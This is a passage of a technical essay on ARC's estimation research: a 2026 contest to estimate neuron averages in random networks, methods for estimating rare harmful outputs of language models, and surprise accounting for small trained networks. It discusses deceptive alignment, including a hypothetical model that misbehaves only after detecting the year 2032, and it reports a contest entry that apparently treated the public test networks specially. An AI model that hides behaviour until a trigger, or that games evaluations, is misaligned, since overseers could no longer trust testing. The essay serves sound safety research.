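All these problems are shallow in the sense that the same set of patterns works for every factor. A deep network transforms its activations at every layer, and whatever a projection drops in one layer affects all later layers. ARC and AIcrowd ran the **White-Box Estimation Challenge** in 2026 to find methods that cope better with depth. Each entry receives the weights of a random ReLU MLP and estimates the average activation of every neuron for Gaussian inputs. Only the final layer counts towards the ranking. The rules allow any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote at the launch that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

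The first prize round, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), kept the width at 256, raised the depth from the warm-up round's 8 layers to 32, and set a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per network. Running a network once takes about 4.2 million FLOPs, so the budget allows about 65,000 runs. The reference answers came from about a billion runs.

The score for each network is

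(mean squared error in the final layer) × max(0.1, compute used ÷ budget),

and the lowest average wins. Halving the number of random inputs doubles a sampler's squared error, so plain sampling scores about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ however much of the budget it uses, down to a tenth. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros, which have a squared error of about 0.9. One such failure in a million networks would more than double a sampler's average.

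The prizes total $150,000, with two-thirds for Phase 2. Most of the money goes to the three best scores in each phase. A further $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 go to the best algorithmic contribution. For these awards, the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas over methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

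AIcrowd decides the prizes by re-running submissions on fresh networks. It had not finished the Phase 1 re-run when it launched Phase 2, so the Phase 1 scores below come from the public leaderboard, which is less reliable. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner pointed out a submission that used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private test network but varying numbers on the public ones, as if it handled the public networks specially. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the published methods that its author wrote with AI assistance, reports that a final rescore in August removed the two entries with the lowest scores, neither of which any published technique could explain.

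These are the public results for the entry then in first place and for some of the entries with published methods. The last two columns are in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Entry | Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ednacob (first place) | Unpublished | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| skibidi toilet | Specially chosen inputs, exact corrections in two layers | 2.05 | 0.86 |
| Team Puffi | Specially chosen inputs, with a correction deduced at layer 9 | 1.89 | 0.91 |
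| Team SOX | Sampling, with deduction to find neurons it can simplify | 2.18 | 1.55 |
| Plain sampling, for comparison | Random inputs | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Team Puffi (second entry) | Deduction with fitted coefficients | 26.6 | 16.5 |

### Better-placed inputs

Several of the strongest published entries use *spherical cubature*, which replaces random inputs with a carefully arranged set. An entrant with the username skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*, describes one in detail:

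1. **Remove the length of the input.** A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when the input doubles. The average output is therefore the average length of a Gaussian input, 15.98 in 256 dimensions, times the average output over directions.
2. **Choose the directions.** The set consists of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, together with their opposites, which makes 66,048 in all. Directions from different groups always have an inner product of 1/16 or −1/16. Averaging over this set is exact for every polynomial of degree five or less.
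3. **Randomise the orientation,** so that the set doesn't happen to line up badly with a particular network.
4. **Correct the first two layers.** The weights give the exact mean of each neuron in the first layer and the exact variance of each input to the second layer's ReLUs. The program shifts and rescales the activations to agree with these values.
5. **Skip quiet neurons.** A pilot group of 1,344 inputs goes through the whole network. The other inputs skip neurons that were active for five or fewer of the pilot inputs, and the program adds back an approximation of those neurons' average effect.
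6. **Multiply matrices quickly,** with a method that needs fewer multiplications than the usual one.

On 100 new networks not used in tuning, the entry scored 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, about six times better than plain sampling. Fixing the length and pairing opposite directions cuts the variance by a factor of 1.45, and the arrangement of the directions cuts it by a further factor of 1.57. The rest of the gain comes mostly from doing less arithmetic for each input.

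Like quasi-Monte Carlo, this is not mechanistic in ARC's sense. The reasoning in the first four steps is deductive, but it covers only part of the problem. After opposites are paired, about 36 per cent of the remaining variance lies in components of degree five or less, which the chosen set handles exactly. For the other 64 per cent, which is of higher degree, the entry relies on the inputs being typical. Removing the sixth-degree components too would take at least 2.86 million directions, 43 times as many.

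The census describes a proof by another entrant, Kellen Heraty, that switching to a different fixed set of up to 66,048 directions, even with unequal positive weights, cannot reduce the expected squared error by more than about 0.02 per cent. The proof covers the limiting case of very wide networks with 32 layers. These cubature entries have more than five times the squared error of ednacob's entry, which probably uses a different method, but that method is unknown.

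### Deduction as an assistant

Other entries mix the two approaches. Team SOX's program first estimates the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input by deduction, which takes little compute. It treats a neuron as always off if the mean is more than three standard deviations below zero, and treats the ReLU as linear if the mean is more than three above. It then uses its samples for the neurons in between.

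Team Puffi uses deduction to estimate the sampling error. Its program runs the 66,048 chosen inputs through the network and also deduces the average activations at layer 9 from the weights. The difference between the two sets of averages shows roughly how unrepresentative the inputs are. The program estimates how this difference affects the final layer and subtracts three-quarters of that effect. The correction reduced the squared error by 17.6 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 26 per cent.

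Such corrections are only as good as the deduced averages. skibidi toilet calculated that averaging a sampler's result with an independent deductive estimate lowers the squared error by a tenth only if the deductive estimate takes almost no compute and its squared error is at most nine times the sampler's. The best cumulant estimate tested at the contest's size was 27 times worse than the sampler and used three times the budget.

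### Deduction on its own at depth 32

The same write-up tests two orders of cumulant propagation on the contest's networks. With K = 2, it uses 0.8 per cent of the compute budget and has a squared error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling with the same compute would do about as well, with an error of about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The contest scores don't reflect this near-tie, because the scoring rule counts every entry as using at least a tenth of the budget. With K = 3, the squared error falls to 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, but plain sampling with the same compute would reach about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so at this depth tracking more cumulants makes deduction less competitive.

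An entrant called jamesrahenry compared a deductive baseline with plain sampling at equal compute across five widths and seven depths, and also found that they tied at the contest's size. According to the census, sampling overtook deduction at greater depths in wider networks, from fewer than 24 layers at width 64 to 48 or more at width 1,024.

Two findings suggest that the projection step is the problem. Team Puffi's second entry is a deduction–projection estimator that keeps at most four patterns describing how the covariances vary together, rather than the full set of fourth-order cumulants. It rebuilds the fourth-order terms it needs from those patterns. After 32 layers, its squared error was 48 per cent lower than that of ordinary cumulant propagation with K = 4, and it used about a two-hundredth of the compute. Its error was still about eight times higher than that of the chosen inputs.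 The entry also isn't purely deductive, since the team fitted its coefficients on 160 other networks.

The other finding comes from the entrant trim_qewas, who replaced quantities inside a deductive estimator with their true values, measured by very heavy sampling. With the true means and covariances at every layer, the estimator would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than every entry in the table except ednacob's. Adding each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants would have brought the score to about 0.8 × 10⁻⁸, less than half of ednacob's. These statistics therefore contain enough information to win, but they are hard to compute accurately through 32 layers because nearly all of the error in each layer carries over to the next. Correcting one quantity at a time doesn't work. When trim_qewas put in only the true variances, the final estimate became 8.5 times worse, because errors that had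 been cancelling each other no longer did.

### What follows for matching sampling

ARC's expectation about the best algorithms has not come true so far. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledges that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. No published method that avoids sampling scored better than plain sampling, despite considerable effort. One write-up counted 1,405 graded submissions, and entrants used AI systems heavily to generate and test ideas.

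The matching sampling principle ignores constant factors, so it is compatible with a sixfold advantage at one width and depth. The expectation was also about the best *possible* algorithm, which a few months of competition may not find. But the contest weakens the argument that random networks are a nearly finished base case for explaining trained ones. The methods with proven guarantees need a network that is wide relative to its depth, and the entrants improved mainly by placing inputs better and processing them faster. ARC can't dismiss these entries as an unfair comparison, because it has argued that its principle, if true, nearly covers clever samplers too.

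For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget of 2⁴¹ FLOPs again allows about 65,000 runs. Entrants had until 17 October 2026 to submit. Based on jamesrahenry's measurements, deduction should beat plain sampling at that size, but cubature and the other improved samplers should be harder to beat.

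## Estimating the probability of very rare outputs

Sampling did better than deduction on deep networks when every input contributed to the average. Sampling is weakest on events that almost no input triggers, so deduction could improve on it most there. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents estimating these probabilities as a possible way to limit the worst behaviour of AI systems, including *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave. In his talk, Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Almost no input today would trigger the change, but most inputs in 2032 might.

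### Why zero is hard to beat

An estimator can satisfy the matching sampling principle while answering 0 for rare failures. If a failure has probability p below 1/N, answering 0 gives a squared error of p², which is smaller than the expected squared error of about p/N from N random runs.

If an output has probability p = 10⁻⁶ and the sampler draws N = 5,695 samples, for example, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that none of the samples contains the output and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1/5,695, which is about 176 times the true probability. The sampler's root mean squared error is 13 times the true probability, while always answering 0 gives an error equal to the true probability.

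Zero is nevertheless a useless answer for anyone deciding whether a risk is tolerable, so research on rare events mostly uses other measures of error. One is the *Itakura–Saito loss*,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where q is the estimate. It depends only on the ratio of p to q, and it penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Someone unsure of p minimises the expected loss by reporting the average of the values they consider possible, weighted by how likely each is. The table compares four estimates of a true probability of 10⁻⁷.

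| Estimate | Squared error (× 10⁻¹⁴) | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared error in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.81 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 81 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9,801 | 3.6 | 4 |

By squared error, 0 is far better than an estimate ten times too high. By the other two measures it is infinitely bad.

### A benchmark on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Hilton, 2024) was ARC's first empirical study. (Wilson Wu, first author of the work on cumulant propagation, is a different person.) Wu and Hilton studied how often transformers with one, two and four layers give a particular token t the highest logit when the input is random.

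They defined eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English words. In each, the tokens at different positions are independent, so the exact probability of any input is known. To find the true probabilities of output tokens, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimators were limited to 2¹⁶ runs, so every target had a probability below 1 in 65,536, the reciprocal of the number of runs.

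Two of the methods use importance sampling, with a *proposal* distribution in which the target token wins more often. They weight each success by how likely the input was originally, divided by how likely the proposal made it. *Independent token gradient importance sampling* (ITGIS) builds its proposal gradually:

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, starting with the original distribution.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit. This gives a score for every possible token at every position, which approximates how much that token would raise the logit.
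3. Multiply each token's original probability by exp(score/T) and rescale so that the probabilities at each position sum to 1. The constant T controls how far the proposal departs from the original.
4. Repeat, averaging the scores over many inputs, and compute the weighted fraction of inputs on which the target wins.

ITGIS chooses each token independently, so it can't favour tokens that raise the target's logit only in combination. *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) can, because its proposal weights each whole input by the input's original probability times exp(logit/T), where the logit is the target's logit on that input. To draw from this distribution, MHIS takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step, it uses gradients to suggest a replacement for one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their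 weights.

Both methods need to find inputs that trigger the event. If the search misses a kind of input that accounts for much of the probability, the estimate will usually be too low. If it finds no inputs that trigger the event, the estimate is 0.

### Activation extrapolation

The other two methods work even if the target output is never observed. **Activation extrapolation** runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target output.

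The simpler version, *Gaussian logit difference* (GLD), measures the difference between the target's logit and the highest other logit on each sample, then fits a bell curve to these differences. If their average is −10 and their standard deviation is 2, the model outputs the target only when the difference is above zero, which is five standard deviations above average and has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The method assumes that the bell curve still fits far outside the range of the samples.

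**Quadratic logit decomposition** (QLD) makes a weaker assumption about shape and a stronger one about independence:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and store the last layer's activations, from which the model computes its logits.
2. Shift and rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is called *whitening*.
3. Split each activation into a part a, along a single direction that favours the target token, and a remainder b.
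4. Treat a and b as independent. Combine every a with every b, and return the fraction of the n² combinations for which the target wins.

For example, suppose b is a single number and the target wins when a + b exceeds 4. Three inputs give the pairs (2.5, 0.3), (0.1, 2.2) and (−1, −0.4). No pair adds up to 4, so sampling estimates the probability as 0. QLD combines every a with every b, and one of the nine combinations, 2.5 + 2.2 = 4.7, exceeds 4, so it estimates 1/9. With 65,536 inputs, QLD has 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of runs used to find the true probabilities, and it can quickly count those that exceed the threshold without trying each one.

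QLD applies the presumption of independence to a and b, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. If large values of a never occur together with large values of b, the combination that gave 4.7 can't happen in the real model, and the estimate is too high.

### Importance sampling came first, with a caveat

Importance sampling had the lowest Itakura–Saito loss, followed by activation extrapolation and then naive sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. QLD stopped improving beyond a certain amount of compute, and Wu and Hilton traced this to its independence assumption, which fitted the activations poorly.

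This result counts against ARC's approach, since the methods closest to its ideas did worse. But these methods were first attempts and modelled only the last layer, and the way Wu and Hilton scored them affected the result. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of 0, so they replaced each raw estimate x with a·xᶜ + b before scoring it. They fitted the constants a, b and c to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which nobody would know in practice.

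Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment. Their loss stays finite when the estimate is 0 and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. ITGIS and MHIS often returned 0 for the rarest tokens and lost their lead. QLD never returned 0, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

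They also introduced a method that searches among activations instead of inputs. It uses *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The program starts with a population of typical activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, and copies the rest. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes them back past the cutoff, and repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. If a fifth of the population passes each of ten cutoffs, the estimated probability is 0.2¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷.

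When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate.

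Splitting among activations also requires an assumption about the tail. The program moves its copies according to a fitted distribution, which treats the whitened components as independent and gives extreme values more probability than a bell curve does. In tuning runs, the loss with a bell curve was typically about five times higher. The fitted distribution still missed some of the structure, which caused severe underestimates on the hexadecimal inputs. Some activations the search reaches may not correspond to any real input.

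The benchmark's measured probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should be the model's output only about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48 per cent. Parulekar and Liu found that the estimators' errors varied much more than this from token to token, so the noise doesn't explain the overall pattern.

Wu and Hilton give a theoretical reason to look beyond importance sampling. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled summary 256 bits long, equals a particular value. No known search can find such an input, so importance sampling would return 0. Someone who understood the mechanism could treat the bits as independent coin tosses and estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. The benchmark includes no case like this, and its inputs are simple enough for search to work fairly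 often.

### A threshold on a random network

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events in random networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, using 205 random seeds. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if a neuron's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. The estimator tracked cumulants up to third order and used about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

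For probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 per cent. (This is the root mean squared error divided by the root mean squared probability, over neurons with similar probabilities.) A sampler would need about 6.3 million runs to be as accurate, more than a thousand times the budget. Cumulant propagation outperformed every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

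The baselines show where the advantage comes from. Below 1/N, the methods ranked as follows:

1. Cumulant propagation.
2. Sampling to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of each neuron's input, then calculating the tail from these.
3. Sampling to estimate only the mean and variance, then using the tail of a bell curve, much as GLD does.
4. Always answering 0.
5. Naive sampling.

The third method did about as well when deduction supplied the mean and variance, so most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. A short calculation shows why they matter so much in the tail. A bell curve exceeds its mean by four standard deviations with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the distribution has a skewness of 0.1 (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation), the first correction is

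(0.1/6) × (4² − 1) × 0.000134 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵,

where 0.000134 is the height of the bell curve at that point. This slight asymmetry therefore doubles the estimate. At five standard deviations, it triples it.

The same calculation shows how the method can fail. With a skewness of −0.1, the corrected estimate is negative at both points, which is impossible for a probability. Far enough into the tail, the corrections become larger than the estimate they correct. This probably helps explain why no method was clearly better than answering 0 at the smallest probabilities. Cumulant propagation must assume that the cumulants it drops have little effect at the threshold, which becomes less plausible as the threshold rises.

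### Why the two rankings differ

Modelling the activations beat naive sampling in both studies. The studies conflict less than they appear to, because Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with importance sampling. A search for inputs that push one neuron over a threshold might also do well on their networks, because the gradients are easy to compute.

The networks also differ in how their activations are distributed. In a wide random network, each neuron's input is close to Gaussian, and a few cumulants describe most of the deviation. Training gives a transformer's activations a few components that are far larger than the rest and take extreme values much more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution. No one has a comparable theory of how those deviations behave. QLD and GLD fit a distribution to sampled activations and extrapolate it, without deriving anything from the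 earlier layers' weights. Their worse results are therefore little evidence about what a deduction through the whole transformer could achieve, and nobody has yet carried one out.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Commercial language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer one time and a refusal the next. Several research groups now estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. This is a different problem from estimating how often random inputs cause a failure.

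The rate at which a model complies with harmful requests is often low but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it generated one answer to each by always choosing the most likely token, but it complied at least once with 74 per cent when it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

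The rate for each request was estimated by sampling from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. But building the modified model requires examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to obtain when the behaviour is very rare.

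Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this requirement by training the proposal model on a smoother signal of progress towards the event. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For the family of events whose true probabilities they could check most reliably, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than naive sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even when training is counted. On GPT-2 Small, an estimate from 128 samples was typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95 per cent of repeated runs.

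Importance sampling makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, but the proposal distribution has to cover the whole tail. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with probability 10⁻⁶. If the proposal raises the first to 10 per cent and lowers the second to 10⁻⁹, a thousand samples will contain about a hundred failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate will be about 10⁻⁶, half the true total, and the samples will agree too closely to reveal the error. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise proposals that move too far from the original model, and they monitor how unequal the importance weights become. Neither precaution can reveal a kind of failure that the proposal never produces.

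*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of a proposal model. The method pauses at intervals and shifts more of its sampling to the unfinished answers that look most likely to lead to the event. Because it depends on early signs, it helps little when the event arises abruptly from an ordinary-looking answer.

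*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a random walk through whole answers, guided by a numerical score. Its experiments map how the scores are distributed, but Yang and colleagues point out that the reference values come from naive sampling, so the extreme tails are unverified. When they tested the method, it found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

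### Extrapolating to deployment scale

A developer may test only a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions from users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment will be. For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest results using **extreme value theory**, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples.

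Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

with constants C and k that come from the fitted line. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many prompts has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. Continuing the pattern gives about 0.002 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

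Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. Its forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a single curve to all the test prompts. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. When the extreme-value method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, it was within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of cases.

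These forecasts are useful given so little data, but they extended to at most about a thousand times the size of the test. A deployment with billions of prompts would require extrapolating much further from the same ten points. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but an adversary has good reason to send different ones.

Angell and colleagues combine the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure the risk of each test prompt and extreme value theory to predict the risk of prompts they haven't tested. *Predicting rare LLM failures* (2026) extrapolates across models instead of prompts. It blends the model under study with one that fails often, measures the failure rate of blends where failures are common, and follows the trend back to the original model. The logarithm of the failure rate fell in a nearly straight line once the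 rate was below 50 per cent, but this pattern was only observed empirically and may not hold elsewhere.

All such extrapolations assume that the rare failure lies on the same trend as the more common ones. Hilton's model whose failure is triggered by the year 2032 might have no such trend. If the trigger is a sharp test of the date, prompts from 2026 would all have elicitation probabilities near zero, and the ten highest would reflect unrelated mistakes. To account for the trigger, an estimate needs either an input that activates it or an analysis of the mechanism inside the network.

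## Scoring an explanation of a small trained network

An analysis that explained most of a network's behaviour could still miss a trigger like the 2032 date, so anyone relying on it would need to know how complete it was. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks for testing how complete an explanation is. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC failed to reach that level of understanding with the next largest network it studied in depth, which has 432.

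For ARC, explaining why a trained network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss or, for these networks, its accuracy. Such an estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses among ten positions, 10 per cent is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that can be made without looking at the weights. ARC therefore scores estimates by their squared error for a given amount of compute, with random sampling as the benchmark. It also has a stricter score, **surprise accounting**, which measures how much of the network's success is still a coincidence given the explanation.

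### Counting coincidences in bits

An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row has ten bits. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

One term of the score, the explanation's own surprise, counts everything about the network that had to be checked and could have turned out otherwise. The other measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew the explanation. ARC compares the two terms to the length and tightness of a compact proof, except that both terms are in bits and can be added.

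ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed into two halves with seven AND or OR gates each, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
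| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so its surprise is one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe and raises the chance of TRUE only to 78 per cent. The last pattern takes another seven bits and shows that one half always outputs the opposite of the other. One of the two must then be TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE and the surprise falls to zero.

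ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. It takes k bits of optimisation to select something that only one in 2ᵏ random candidates would match. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random, adding a negated copy of it and joining the two with an OR gate. This fixed the same 23 choices that are counted in the explanation's total, so there is no reason to expect a lower one.

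The same comparison defines **full understanding** of a trained network. An explanation achieves it if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. A lookup table can pass this test. If a network has memorised some facts and no explanation has lower total surprise than a list of those facts, the list is good enough.

### Ten parameters

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each is a *recurrent neural network* (RNN), which reads the numbers one at a time and updates the same d neurons after each one:

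new h = ReLU(Ah + bx).

Here x is the latest number, h is the list of the d neurons' values (all zero at the start), A is a d × d grid of weights, and b is a list of d weights. After the last of the n numbers, an n × d grid of weights turns h into one logit for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest logit. A network with two neurons and two numbers has 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 weights.

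The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The trained network gets this wrong for about one in 13,000 pairs of standard Gaussian numbers.

The network's method is easiest to see in a tidier version that ARC built by hand. In that version, A has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and b is (1, −1). After the network reads x₀ and x₁, its neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The output weights turn these into logits of x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, so the network always picks the smaller number.

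The trained network's weights have the same signs but less convenient sizes. ARC first rescales the neurons so that the entries of b are exactly 1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Let Δ be the second position's logit minus the first's. It should be positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₀ < x₁. The ReLUs divide the plane of possible pairs into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

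Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive.

Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and Δ has the right sign throughout them. In one, for example, x₀ is positive, x₁ is smaller than x₀, and Δ is proportional to rx₀ − x₁, where r is a weight in A that is at least 1. Δ is therefore positive, as it should be.

The other two wedges contain the line itself. The network switches its answer where Δ = 0, and this happens exactly on the line only if a₀ = a₁. In the trained network, the two coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The switch therefore happens along a line tilted by about 2⁻¹² radians, and the network is wrong in the two thin slivers between the lines, one on each side of the origin. Pairs of independent standard Gaussians are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the predicted error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle:

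2⁻¹¹ ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The estimate took a few arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four one-sided wedges;
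- 22 bits for finding that a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two wedges.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is essentially exact. However, 36 bits should be enough, because the four comparisons in the second item already follow from the sizes of the weights in A, just as r ≥ 1 implies a₀ ≥ a₁ in the example above.

ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, which would take about as many bits of optimisation as the explanation contains. But nobody has measured that optimisation, so ARC's verdict depends on a judgement about what training had to do. The only firm limit on the optimisation is the amount of information in the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. That is eight times the number of bits in the explanation, so it does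 little to confirm that the two match.

### Thirty-two parameters

Checking every region in turn stops working as the sequence gets longer, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps and each region adds to the surprise. The total surprise soon exceeds the information in the weights, and therefore any possible amount of optimisation. The calculation also eventually takes more computation than sampling.

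The next model has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC reduced the number of checks by using *approximate symmetries*. The hand-built network for two numbers has an exact symmetry. Changing the sign of both inputs swaps its two neurons and reverses the sign of Δ, so analysing three of the wedges also covers the other three. In trained networks, such symmetries hold only approximately, so relying on one reduces computation and surprise but introduces some error into the estimate.

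ARC produced two estimates of this model's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of compute. An estimate for a single network can be close by luck, so ARC averaged the squared error over many copies of the network with random noise added to their weights. Its method was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model too, but is less sure. Michael Sklar, one of ARC's correspondents, used the analysis to help design a better model by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

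### Running maxima in a larger network

The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Its number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. Gross and colleagues proved useful accuracy bounds for the Max-of-4 transformer, which has 19 times as many weights but no ReLUs, whereas the 432-parameter model applies 16 ReLUs at each of ten steps.

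Sixteen neurons over ten steps allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Many of these can never occur, but there are still far too many to check individually. ARC instead looked for recognisable features, as circuit researchers usually do, and found a group of five neurons that receive almost no input from the other eleven. In the table below, Nᵢ is the value of neuron i before the update, and x is the latest number. The last column gives the values after the network has read 3, 1, 5 and 2.

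| Neuron | New value (approximately) | What it holds | After 3, 1, 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | N₂ + N₄ | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄) | How far the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | ReLU(N₂ + N₄ − x) | The maximum so far, minus x | 3 |
| 6 | ReLU(N₂ − x) | The maximum without the next-to-last number, minus x | 1 |
| 1 | ReLU(N₂ + N₄ + N₆ − N₇ − x) | The maximum without the third-to-last number, minus x | 3 |

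Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the *running maximum*, the largest number so far. Neurons 6 and 1 hold *leave-one-out maxima*, which are useful for this task because omitting a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the example, x is 2, so neuron 6 implies a maximum of 3 without the 5, and neuron 1 implies a maximum of 5 without the 1. So the largest number is 5 and the second-largest is 3.

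ARC extended this idea to a hand-built model that uses 22 neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. These maxima all start from 0, so they generally can't identify the second-largest number when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive. This happens in 11 of every 1,024 sequences, or 1.1 per cent, and may account for most of the model's errors.

### Why the features did not give an estimate

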